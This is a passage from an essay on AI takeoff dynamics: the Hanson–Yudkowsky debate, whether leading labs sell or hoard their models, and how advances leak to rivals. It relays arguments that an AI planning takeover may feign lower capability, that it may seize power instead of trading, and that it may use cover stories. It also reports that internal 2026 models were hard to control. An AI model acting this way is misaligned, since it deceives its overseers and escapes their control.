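AlphaGo, a program made by DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. It had learned partly from records of human games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side, because the program had improved after DeepMind discarded everything people had learned about Go, which was content in Hanson's sense. The program also improved very quickly, even though it did not redesign itself.

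Hanson replied that one large event shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large such events usually are. A seismologist who knows how often big earthquakes happen does not revise that estimate after each one. Hanson said two big lumps in a row would have been stronger evidence. In 2019, he told AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

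Hanson also objected that Go is too narrow to be a guide. A small team working in secret can sometimes greatly improve one product. But a country's output depends on thousands of products, so no single innovation changes it much, and a country that stopped exchanging ideas with others would mostly hurt itself. He thought an AI able to do most human work would need a range of abilities more like a country's than a product's.

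The strength of this objection depends on whether general ability is a collection of separate skills. If it consists of a hundred separate skills of equal value, a breakthrough that doubles one of them raises the total by 1 percent. If one way of learning underlies all hundred, improving it improves them all. We can't tell from AlphaGo Zero which is true, because it learned only one game.

Progress that is steady inside a project can still surprise its competitors. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained little new technology compared with earlier AI. The program's strength may have risen quite steadily from month to month inside DeepMind, but competitors saw only the finished program.

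### A slightly worse version first

By then Christiano had become the main defender of gradual progress. In a 2018 essay, he argued that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have a slightly worse one that has already transformed the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes his late-2021 debate with Yudkowsky. Christiano predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

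He reasons that many companies want useful AI and will build and sell any version good enough to be worth money. A project that reaches some powerful ability will therefore face rivals who already have something nearly as good, and governments and companies that have begun to use those rivals' systems. The same would apply to self-improvement, since an AI that is mediocre at improving AI should exist before one that is great at it.

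Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has technical precursors, but he denied that the precursors have nearly the same effect as the invention itself. An AI with 19 of 20 crucial insights might be far less than 95 percent as useful as one with all 20. An hour before the Chicago reactor sustained its chain reaction, it was nearly finished but of little use. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slower versions of their first successful airplane.

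The 2022 post illustrates the point with an AI whose intelligence triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate stays constant, but people who cannot measure the AI's intelligence directly see little change and then a sudden transformation.

Yudkowsky gave two other reasons why the economy might not grow smoothly. Regulators can hold back a useful technology such as self-driving cars for years, whereas an AI that seizes power does not need their approval. An AI that plans to seize power may also pretend to be less capable than it is until it can win. Both reasons could hold even if the technology itself advances in small steps.

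His main example of a technical step was again the chimpanzee. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spacecraft. The transition to humans took about seven million of the 500 million years since animals with complex bodies became common. On the same scale, the equivalent step in the history of AI since 1955 would take about a year. The blog post itself calls this comparison very unlikely and forced.

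Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology, so a simple change that would have made them much better inventors could go unused for millions of years. The post compares this to a company that designs excellent products but has never had a sales department, and whose sales shoot up when it opens one. AI companies work hard to make their products useful, so they should find such simple changes early.

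Yudkowsky thought this missed why chimpanzees are so limited. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and other fields that our ancestors never needed, yet brains that evolved for making hand axes and outwitting other people could learn them all. He concluded that some designs open up many fields at once. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks that such changes probably existed, and that the real question is whether people would fail to find the equivalent changes in AI.

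Christiano's argument is most convincing for abilities that companies measure and sell. If a small change made an AI ten times better at programming, several companies would be looking for it. He has less reason to expect gradual progress in abilities that nobody tests, or that an AI has a reason to hide. Gradual progress would not by itself keep rivals close together, because if progress were fast enough, a project a few months behind could be far weaker.

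### Insights and scale in deep learning

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has provided better evidence about architecture than either man had in 2008. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much several innovations reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given level. The largest reduction came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which processes all the words in a passage together. Another reduction came from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla work, which found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

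| Change | Reduction in compute needed, at 2023 scale | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other innovations tested | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so each share is a fraction of the logarithm of the total gain. On these figures, progress was extremely lumpy. If halving the compute needed counts as doubling effectiveness, the transformer alone provided more than eight doublings, equivalent to more than eight of Hanson's twenty hypothetical insights. Hanson had not expected any one architecture to matter that much.

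However, the size of the step depended on how much compute a developer had. In training runs of about 10^15 calculations, all the innovations together reduced the compute needed by only about 8-fold. The 352-fold figure applies to runs about ten million times larger, and is extrapolated from small experiments. A team with a few computers in 2017 could not have used the transformer to overtake everyone, because most of the advantage did not exist at that scale. The advantage grew over the following years as the largest developers spent more. Even the full 352-fold gain was well short of Christiano's 10,000-fold, or of a million-fold. The estimates also leave out the practice on tasks that developers now give models after the initial training.

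Progress has been fairly steady between changes of architecture. Models have improved predictably as developers increased the compute, the data and the number of weights. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had about a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. This fits Christiano's view that a slightly worse version comes before each better one. But what the models can be used for could still change suddenly, since a small reduction in errors can be enough to make an AI reliable for a whole job.

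The two 2008 forecasts look mixed in this light. Yudkowsky was right that a fairly simple learning method could produce a very wide range of abilities without developers programming each one. But he expected the builders to need a deep understanding of intelligence. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky collected, he rejected neural networks for his own work and mocked a plan to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural network on it. He likened such plans to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". The leading companies have since done something very similar, and they still understand their models only partly.

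Yudkowsky conceded some of this in 2021. He said that deep learning had scaled and generalized much faster, and earlier, than in the picture he had defended against Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than his forecasts. He also said that deep learning's training methods had opened another route to some mental abilities, through absorbing huge numbers of shallow patterns. He thought the models of that time were broad but less deeply general than a chimpanzee, and that a deeper kind of generality might still arrive suddenly.

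Hanson was wrong about how AI would get its knowledge. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and he expected general ability to require many specialized tools. Neural networks learned from raw text instead, as Yudkowsky's approach would suggest, so architecture mattered more than Hanson thought. But Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do this when they train on much of what people have written, which makes human content more important than Yudkowsky thought.

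Hanson did much worse on timing. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that the AI boom at the time looked like earlier ones. By 2026, AI agents were doing a substantial part of the research at leading companies. This is strong evidence against his forecast of slow progress but only weak evidence against his forecast of small steps, because many small steps can happen quickly.

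### The case for a large step still to come

Some researchers think the decisive large step is still to come. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and that someone will eventually discover. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a single learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. Its design fits in a fairly small genome, and the same design allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

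Byrnes guesses that an AI of this kind could reach human level after training on something like one gaming computer's graphics chip, and that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to a superintelligent one would take at most about 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027* has AIs doing millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. Byrnes therefore expects a sharp local takeoff even without recursive self-improvement. He thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world could use the method once it was known, so the first project's lead would depend on acting before the method spread.

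He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions, but no industry had been spending billions to find any of these. The cortex is good evidence that a very efficient learning method exists but, like the flaws in the brain, it is little evidence of when anyone will find that method.

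The argument also assumes that language models will stop well short of superintelligence, which Byrnes believes but does not argue for in the essay. If they keep improving, they may find the new method themselves, and more than one company will have models that can search for it. Byrnes doubts that language models will find it and expects them to be useful research tools for the people who do.

### Specialized services or general models

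Like innovations, AI systems can be lumpy, if one system does many different tasks. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report that advanced AI would more likely consist of many specialized services. One service might translate, another write software and a third test it, often with different firms supplying them. Some services would develop new ones, so AI could speed up AI research without any single agent rewriting itself. In Drexler's account, no service would have a broad enough task to take over the world.

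Hanson reviewed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) and found that it fit his own views. He compared the fear of one all-purpose AI to the old prediction, by Marx and others, that capitalism would end with a few giant firms running everything. Firms grow when they need to coordinate their work tightly or cannot write good contracts with outside suppliers. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. He expected large AI systems to need a lot of internal structure, as other software does.

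The critics Hanson quotes expected general systems to work better. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that in image recognition and language, a network trained on a whole task usually beat a system that people had divided into parts. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, noted that many complex tasks are hard to divide neatly. He added that if many services need similar abilities, combining them in one system will probably be more efficient.

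Ngo's prediction has held up well. Leading developers now spend heavily to train one general model, then adapt it at much lower cost to translation, programming, customer service and other work. Drexler was right about some of what followed, since companies sell access to these models as services and often divide a job among many copies with different instructions. But the copies share the same underlying model, and only a few firms can afford to make the best models.

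An example shows why general models concentrate the industry. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and building a separate AI for each one costs $1 billion. Automating all of them costs $1 trillion, but any firm with $1 billion can enter the market. Suppose instead that a general model costs $50 billion, and adapting it to each task costs $10 million. The total falls to $60 billion, but a firm needs $50 billion before it can start.

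General models make a local takeoff more plausible than it would be in the world of specialized AI systems that Drexler describes. A better general model improves many abilities at once, which weakens Hanson's objection that breakthroughs in single products average out. There are also few serious competitors, which Hanson himself lists as a factor that tends to widen the gap between the best and the second best. Other firms can still build on the best models, but only while the developers choose to sell access.

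## Whether the leader sells its advances or keeps them

A company with the best AI model can sell access to it, publish the methods behind it, or keep it for its own use. UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, planned to keep its advances. Most real companies sell, because they need to earn back what they spent. Selling gives rivals part of the leader's advantage, so the leader's chance of pulling further ahead depends partly on which choice pays better.

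### The case for trade

During the 2008 debate, Hanson reposted parts of his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He thought futurists expected far too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagined space colonies that would supply their own materials and energy, although colonies under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants those. Drexler imagined a single machine that could manufacture goods with little outside help. Hanson saw the small AI project that takes over the world as another example. He suspected that such ideas come naturally because our ancestors lived in small tribes that made most of what they used.

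Hanson wrote that for a small group to break away, progress in its field would have to depend only on advances in that field, and the group would have to be able to keep producing those advances by itself. Great progress in that field would also have to be enough to take over everything else. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade are still far ahead of them.

An AI company's suppliers share in its success. If a better model doubles what the company can earn from each chip, the chipmaker can raise its prices and spend the extra income on designing better chips, which it will also sell to the company's rivals.

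A seller also reaches more users. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky illustrates this with the novelist Stephen King, who sells each book to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other people's books with the proceeds. King would gain almost nothing by keeping a novel to himself. The comparison is weaker for an AI that does research, because its owner can use it to build the next AI.

Yudkowsky accepted most of this for ordinary companies. In one of the posts he and Hanson collected, he considers a firm that creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If a private tool makes its own people 50 percent more productive, the firm's total progress rises by only 0.5 percent, so it might as well sell the tool. But if the firm created 80 percent of the progress it used, the same tool would add 40 percent. The case for trade therefore weakens as a project creates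 more of the progress it uses.

Yudkowsky made the same point about supplies. Engelbart needed Intel's chips and the electric company's power, and his tools could not help either supplier improve as long as he kept them secret. A project that makes its own inputs can improve those too. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), an essay in an investing newsletter, reports that OpenAI's models helped design the company's Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a neural network, code the models wrote for the chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. This is a step toward OpenAI making its own inputs, but other companies own the chip factories.

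### Whether AIs can exchange what they have learned

In 2008, Yudkowsky thought AI projects would have little to trade even if they wanted to. He imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even if both run the same program. If their designs also differ, exchanging ideas is harder still. Chess programmers could get databases of past games, but they couldn't buy an understanding of chess to plug into a new system. It was easier to give each program the raw data and let it learn everything again.

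He expected the same difficulty with improvements to an AI's own code. An AI can change its own program much more easily than it can adapt the change for an AI that works differently. A few general algorithms might be worth selling, but only an AI that already understood AI design could use them, and he expected a takeoff to have begun by then.

Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that almost every technology starts in many different forms and then settles on one. Inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes before the familiar versions became standard. He thought AI designs differed so much because the researchers were visionaries who cared more about writing papers than about building working systems. He expected that commercial developers would try much harder to follow common standards, and that loners who started from scratch would rarely beat groups that shared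 their improvements.

Designs have since converged, as Hanson predicted. Yudkowsky was right that learned skills would be hard to move between different designs, but he did not foresee how little this would matter. Today's models read and write ordinary language and computer code, so nobody had to build them a common language. In a process called distillation, a developer can train one model on thousands of solved problems that another model has written out. The second model still has to learn from data, as Yudkowsky expected, but the data now contain much of what the first model worked out.

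Customers also found it simpler to rent a model. A bank that wants better translations can send its documents to a better model and pay for the result, instead of importing that skill into an AI of its own. The customer gets to use the model's abilities but doesn't learn how to build a better one.

Sharing is still easiest inside a company, which can update thousands of copies of a model at once because they all have the same weights. Yudkowsky allowed for this exception, and it gives the originating company some advantage. But incompatible designs are no longer a good reason to expect one project to develop in isolation. If a leader's advances stay inside the company today, it is mostly because the company chose to keep them.

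### When silence pays more than any sale

Yudkowsky's other argument against trade applies even if all AIs have the same design. In his example, an AI finds a trick that will make it superintelligent within five seconds. A footnote adds that another AI offers a billion dollars for the trick after one second, but the finder still does better by staying silent for the remaining time and taking over the universe.

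The footnote applies only to a discovery that is powerful enough and that its owner can use very quickly. It also assumes that the buyer has different goals from the owner. If the two AIs had the same goals, the owner would lose nothing by sharing the discovery.

Yudkowsky had described a slower version in 2008. In it, several countries run researchers as software at 10,000 times human speed. One country finds a way to make them 50 percent faster and has it for 50 minutes before anyone else. In that time, its rivals' researchers do almost a year of work. Its own do nearly half a year more, and may use the extra time to find the next improvement. The countries could agree to share everything, but each would have to trust the others not to hold back a similar improvement.

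In his example, an AI that has just gained an overwhelming advantage and does not care about people gets 10 units of what it wants by sharing and trading, or 1,000 by taking over. Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but he objected that people can describe any big new technology as winner-take-all. If enough of them believe it, they will stop sharing and start the war they feared. He thought it would be much better if AI firms sought profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on one another, and he asked for a specific reason to think AI was different from earlier technologies.

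Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing three ways technology might develop. If progress is smooth enough, nobody pulls far ahead even when everyone hoards their advances. If it is steeper, a hoarder can build on its own advances until it dominates, but sharing prevents this. If there are sudden cliffs, one project may make a discovery that lets it take over, even if everyone had shared everything until the day before. Hanson's self-fulfilling war is possible only in the second case. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably fit that case, but that AI had cliffs.

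The history of deep learning so far looks more like the steeper case. Even the transformer gave most of its advantage gradually. If that continues, nobody will face the five-second choice, and whether the leader sells or hoards its advances will have much more effect on how far ahead it gets.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows when selling or hoarding benefits the leader more. Suppose a leader and a rival each make 12 months of ordinary progress in a year. The leader then builds a model that speeds up research for whoever uses it. If it hoards the model, only the leader speeds up. If it sells access, the rival buys it and speeds up equally, but the revenue lets the leader double its research compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling compute while labor stays the same raises progress by about 37 percent.

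| Speed-up from the model | Leader's choice | Leader's progress (months) | Rival's progress (months) | Leader pulls ahead by (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Hoard | 13.2 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| 1.1 times | Sell | 18.0 | 13.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 times | Hoard | 36.0 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| 3 times | Sell | 49.2 | 36.0 | 13.2 |

Selling a slightly better model widens the lead more than keeping it, because the money is worth more than exclusive use, but the reverse is true of a much better model. Both choices widen the lead equally when the speed-up from the model is about 1.6 times. If the extra compute bought with the money multiplies the leader's progress by c, keeping the model is better when the speed-up is greater than 1 ÷ (2 − c). Once c reaches 2, which under this formula takes nearly five times the compute, selling is better however large the speed-up is.

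In both cases, the leader makes more progress by selling its advances, but its lead over the rival is smaller. A company that wants the best possible AI should therefore sell, while one that wants the largest possible lead may prefer to keep its advances to itself.

Selling also looks worse if the leader has to wait for the chips it buys with the proceeds. If they arrive six months after the sale, the leader gains only half as much from selling, 2.4 months in the first case and 6.6 months in the second. If the whole contest lasts a few days, the chips arrive too late to help, and the calculation supports Yudkowsky's argument for silence.

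The leader's AI gives it an advantage only to the extent that it speeds up research more than the best model its rivals can use. The doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic does not measure this advantage, because some of the AI behind it was on sale to everyone. Suppose the public model makes research 2 times as fast and an unreleased one makes it 2.2 times as fast. Keeping the unreleased model to itself then speeds up the company's research by a factor of only 1.1 relative to the public model, and the company would do better to sell it.

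Selling can also concentrate a market. In the 2011 live debate, Yudkowsky passed on an argument by Shulman that if one firm's software workers ran 10 percent faster than everyone else's, that firm would get all the customers. Hanson answered that products differ in many ways and that a small advantage in one respect seldom matters much. Yudkowsky conceded the point for real markets, which are inefficient. He mentioned a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, yet the less productive ones took ten years to go out of business.

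### Who would pay for a leader that sells nothing

The calculation assumes that a leader who hoards its advances goes without the extra compute. If someone else paid for that compute, hoarding would beat selling in both cases, and the leader would pull ahead by 6 months with the slightly better model and 37 months with the much better one.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that investors, a parent company or a government would probably fund a leading project that kept its advances, and could do so for about five years. His example is DeepMind, which had never made a profit and was costing its parent company roughly a billion dollars a year. Even if AI made technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, he sees no reason why investors would demand their money back 10 to 100 times sooner. A project could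 then go through a great deal of technical change before it had to earn anything.

In his scenario, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the speed-up. Several of them receive huge investments, or governments nationalize them and give them almost unlimited funds. They keep reading everyone else's published research but stop releasing their own.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that a country refusing to sell its technology earns less and so invents less, while its neighbors grow richer by trading. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home. Kokotajlo blames smugglers and spies for that, and thinks technology leaks much more from whole economies than from AI projects. He mainly replies that AI progress comes from a small number of talented people talking face to face, whereas an economy depends on millions of people doing different things. So outsiders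 would find it harder to form a coalition that could make up for what the leader withheld.

This reply is weaker than it once was in one respect, because AI research now needs enormous amounts of equipment as well as talented people. A large technology company could tolerate losing a billion dollars a year. By 2026, as Liberty notes, the leading companies were dealing with hundreds of billions of dollars of infrastructure, and few backers could pay for that over five years without any sales. A government could, and so might investors who were convinced that the first company to reach superintelligence would earn far more than its rivals. But sales are also the easiest way for a company to convince investors that it is ahead.

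### Publishing instead of selling

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* examines what happens when developers give their advances away. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all publishing much of their AI research at the time, partly to help with recruitment. Young researchers build their reputations by publishing, so a company that forbids it will find it harder to hire the best of them. Companies that do original research also become better at understanding and using other people's.

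A company can profit from an idea that everyone is free to copy. Bostrom's example is a mining company that finds a way to extract ore it previously could not reach. Other companies can use the method, but the first one still has its own ore. Copying also takes time, and knowing something even briefly before others do can be valuable. The first company to learn that a technology has become feasible can trade on that knowledge in financial markets. An AI developer could therefore earn money from an advance without selling it or telling anyone.

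Bostrom expected openness to bring competitors closer together. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their compute and data, and more of them can build AI nearly as good as the best. This makes it less likely that a small group will monopolize the benefits, or that a singleton will form.

Bostrom was not sure this would be good. If a developer has finished a superintelligent AI except for six months of work on controlling it, a year's lead gives it time to do that work and still be first. With only a month's lead, it has to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if the safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Bostrom also thought the world might need a singleton to deal with some dangers, such as cheap weapons that nobody can defend against.

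Openness might even help a small group win. If each developer has to make every discovery itself, large groups have a disproportionate advantage. But if developers share everything except one last insight, a small lab's chance of finding it is roughly proportional to its size. A small lab that finds it could take the lead if it already has enough compute to use it. This scenario most resembles Yudkowsky's cliff, where years of sharing do not prevent a takeover.

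Bostrom pointed out that a developer could publish freely while advanced AI was still far off and stop later. Its early ideas would have spread by the critical time anyway. But rivals could not treat its openness as a promise to share the final result, because the developer could stop publishing whenever it liked. When Bostrom wrote, OpenAI had openness "built into its brand identity". *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sold.

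### Private use before release

The leading companies of 2026 mostly keep a new model to themselves for a while and then sell it. In September, soon after OpenAI released Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, said the model "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" (quoted in Liberty). He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI would ship some planned work about six months early.

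This is one manager's impression of product plans, and he had an interest in making Astra sound impressive. It shows that people inside the company saw private access as an advantage over competitors and expected to lose some of that advantage when the model went on sale. It doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research went.

By then OpenAI already had a more capable model that it had not released. A few days later it announced that this model, using about 10,000 agents at once, had found a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. OpenAI was already using the next generation when rivals had only just gained access to the current one. Liberty asks whether such a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". If each unreleased model helps to build its successor before competitors catch up with the previous one, releasing a model does not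 close the gap. Liberty adds that Astra may not have helped to build this successor, and that a company with a slightly weaker model can do better if it is more skilled at using it.

The companies also depend on their customers, some of whom are competitors. Meta, which develops its own models, is reportedly paying billions of dollars a year for Claude. This is the interdependence Hanson hoped for, since Anthropic gets money for chips and Meta gets a better model than its own. But Meta can buy only what Anthropic has released, so the trade limits Anthropic's advantage without removing it.

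### The debate over internal-only models

In November 2026, employees of both companies were debating whether to stop selling their strongest models. Mills based her report on more than two dozen sources, who said the latest models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models.

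These employees were considering hoarding as a safety measure, but it would affect competitors in the same way as hoarding to win, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed. According to Mills, some people would keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. A company that did this would have both revenue and exclusive use of its best model, the most favorable combination in the calculation above.

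The companies' replies did not settle the question. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", but also that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Several employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety, which suggests that the pressure to sell was still strong at a time when Anthropic had just gone public.

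Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects that pressure to weaken. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure access with cloud providers, deal with lawyers, and train the model in skills its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. This work takes effort away from building the next model. Releases that put people out of work may also provoke the government, while private research attracts less attention. The leader can also expect to earn much more from reaching superintelligence first than from selling a little more of its current AI. Patel concludes that companies will hold models back for longer, and that each month of delay will matter more as progress speeds up.

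He bases this prediction on incentives, but this part of his argument leaves out the incentive to earn revenue. Sales pay for compute, as the worked comparison shows, so a company that sells less has to find the money elsewhere. His prediction is most convincing for a company whose investors already believe that superintelligence is close.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a law requiring a company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days first. He argues that if a company cannot control a model well enough to let customers use it, letting the model build its own successor is even more dangerous. He would allow the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up during the wait.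 But domestic competitors could not use it for that research either, so the developer would keep much of its exclusive advantage after the 90 days.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. He thinks they would still earn enough revenue and that the United States would keep its lead over China. A company that wanted its researchers to have a better model would then have to release it, and its rivals could buy it too. The rule would work only if somebody could check what each company was running in its data centers. Otherwise a company could break the rule and gain exclusive use of its best model, which all the others had given up, like the country in Yudkowsky's example that secretly keeps its best trick.

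## How advances leak to competitors

An advance that a company keeps secret can still reach its competitors. An employee may take the idea to a competitor, a spy may copy a file, or a rival may study the finished product and work out how the company made it. Hanson expected such leaks to keep AI projects close together in capability. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secrets long enough to win.

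### Countries and species

Hanson's three precedents (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) differed in how much the pioneers gained over everyone else. In the 2011 live debate included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he said that about half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over new land and half from neighbors copying and interbreeding with them. The pioneers of industry gained some advantage, but they needed a large economy around them and others could copy their methods. Early humans displaced their closest competitors almost completely, which Hanson attributed to chimpanzees being unable to copy human culture or gain much by working alongside people.

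Yudkowsky's two comparisons, China catching up on imported knowledge and human ancestors pulling away from chimpanzees, differ in whether improvements could spread from the leader to others. Yudkowsky notes that a virus can in theory carry a gene between species, but he estimates that about zero genes passed between human ancestors and chimpanzees this way. He adds that if our ancestors' genes had kept spreading to other primates, our ancestors would not have pulled far ahead, even if better brains had increased the evolutionary pressure for still better ones. So even on his account, a feedback loop produces a local takeoff only if the leader's improvements stay with the leader or come too fast for others to copy in time.

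The leading AI developers now build their models in similar ways, so advances can spread between them more as they do between countries than between species. The main barrier is secrecy, which people can break.

### Whether a project could keep its secrets

In the 2011 debate, Hanson said that people in every industry try to keep things secret and fail, so teams rarely get far ahead. Yudkowsky answered that a firm could keep its secrets if it spent a bit more money. When Hanson asked why firms didn't do so, Yudkowsky replied that this was what the National Security Agency (NSA) did, which makes and breaks codes for the US government.

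Hanson thought firms tolerate leaks because they benefit from other firms' leaks. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that departing employees will take ideas with them, but it also hires people who bring ideas from elsewhere. Yudkowsky objected that this is a side effect of where people work, not a deal between firms. He could not think of any group of companies that shared innovations only among themselves. His own institute planned to keep its most important insights private, and he joked that it hoped everyone else would publish theirs. If a project can use other people's advances while keeping its own private, the exchange of leaks Hanson described no longer keeps it level with its competitors.

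The NSA failed to keep its secrets despite a very large security budget. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave journalists a huge collection of its secret documents. In 2016 and 2017 an unidentified group published some of its hacking tools, and criminals and foreign governments soon used them.

An audience member suggested that one key idea leaks more easily than a large body of connected knowledge. Hanson thought the number of ideas mattered more. If a team and its rivals each have thirty insights the other lacks, the team's overall advantage may be small, and ideas leak in both directions. If only one insight matters, one team may have it while nobody else does. Leakage therefore does more to equalize teams if progress consists of many small innovations, as Hanson expected, than if it depends on a few large ones.

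Hanson and Yudkowsky had discussed secrecy more directly in December 2008. Hanson commented that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping security for two years "may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of". Hanson had also argued that an AI that needed goods from outside suppliers would find it harder to build anything undetected, but Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently clever AI to think of good cover stories.

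Their exchange was about hiding a project's existence, not its methods. A project can succeed at hiding one and fail at hiding the other.

### Britain's machines and the Soviet bomb

Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself by law. Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 and began banning the export of textile machinery in 1774. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island, built largely from memory. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843.

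Even so, the leak was slow. Slater's mill opened 21 years after Richard Arkwright patented the spinning machine in 1769, and British manufacturers had spent those years improving their machines and building more of them.

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, is a better test of secrecy because it was a single project under wartime security. It employed more than 100,000 people and hid its purpose from the public for three years, which supports Yudkowsky's remark about two years. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

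Kokotajlo cites those four years as evidence that a leader can stay ahead even when spies are inside its project. But the delay arose because Soviet engineers, even with a stolen design, still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium. The United States had needed about three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project in 1942, with nothing to copy, while the Soviet Union needed four from the start of its full-scale effort in August 1945. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. In AI, chips and power plants take the place of uranium and reactors, so the Soviet case suggests that a thief who lacks them will catch up slowly.

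### Would faster research make leaks faster?

Leaks that are fast by today's standards could still be too slow for competitors to keep up during a takeoff. Kokotajlo argues that even if AI greatly sped up innovation, leaks and successful spying would become only slightly more common, because they would still involve humans working in companies and governments and using much the same internet. In his scenario, spying, leaks and sales cut the leader's advantage from a year to six months, but six months is by then enough for enormous progress. He says he is not very confident about this, because new AI tools might make spying either easier or harder.

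Suppose each advance takes 12 months to reach a competitor. If research continues at today's pace, the competitor is 12 months of progress behind. If research becomes ten times as fast and advances still take 12 months to leak, the competitor is behind by what would take 120 months at today's pace. If advances also leak ten times as fast, that gap stays at 12 months. Kokotajlo's argument therefore depends on which kinds of leak speed up when research does.

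### Publication

A published paper can give every competitor a method on the same day. But it may leave out a lot of practical knowledge, including some that the developer couldn't write down even if it wanted to. Hanson noted in 2008 that manufacturers often don't really know how they achieve the quality they do.

Some companies have already stopped publishing how they build their most advanced models. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training methods, citing competition and safety. Leading Chinese developers still publish many of their methods and weights, so American companies can learn more from Chinese releases than Chinese companies can from American ones. AI could help people write papers much faster, but that would not help followers if the leader had stopped publishing.

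Competitors can also learn of a project when its researchers stop publishing. Yudkowsky compares a secretive AI project to the physicist Leo Szilard, who did not immediately tell the world about nuclear chain reactions. In 1939 Szilard urged other physicists to withhold their results, but a group in Paris published anyway. American physicists later agreed to stop publishing theirs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the leading Americans no longer appeared in the journals and warned Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. AI companies that "go quiet", as Kokotajlo expects, might alarm their rivals in the same way, though Flerov inferred only that a project existed.

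### People who change jobs

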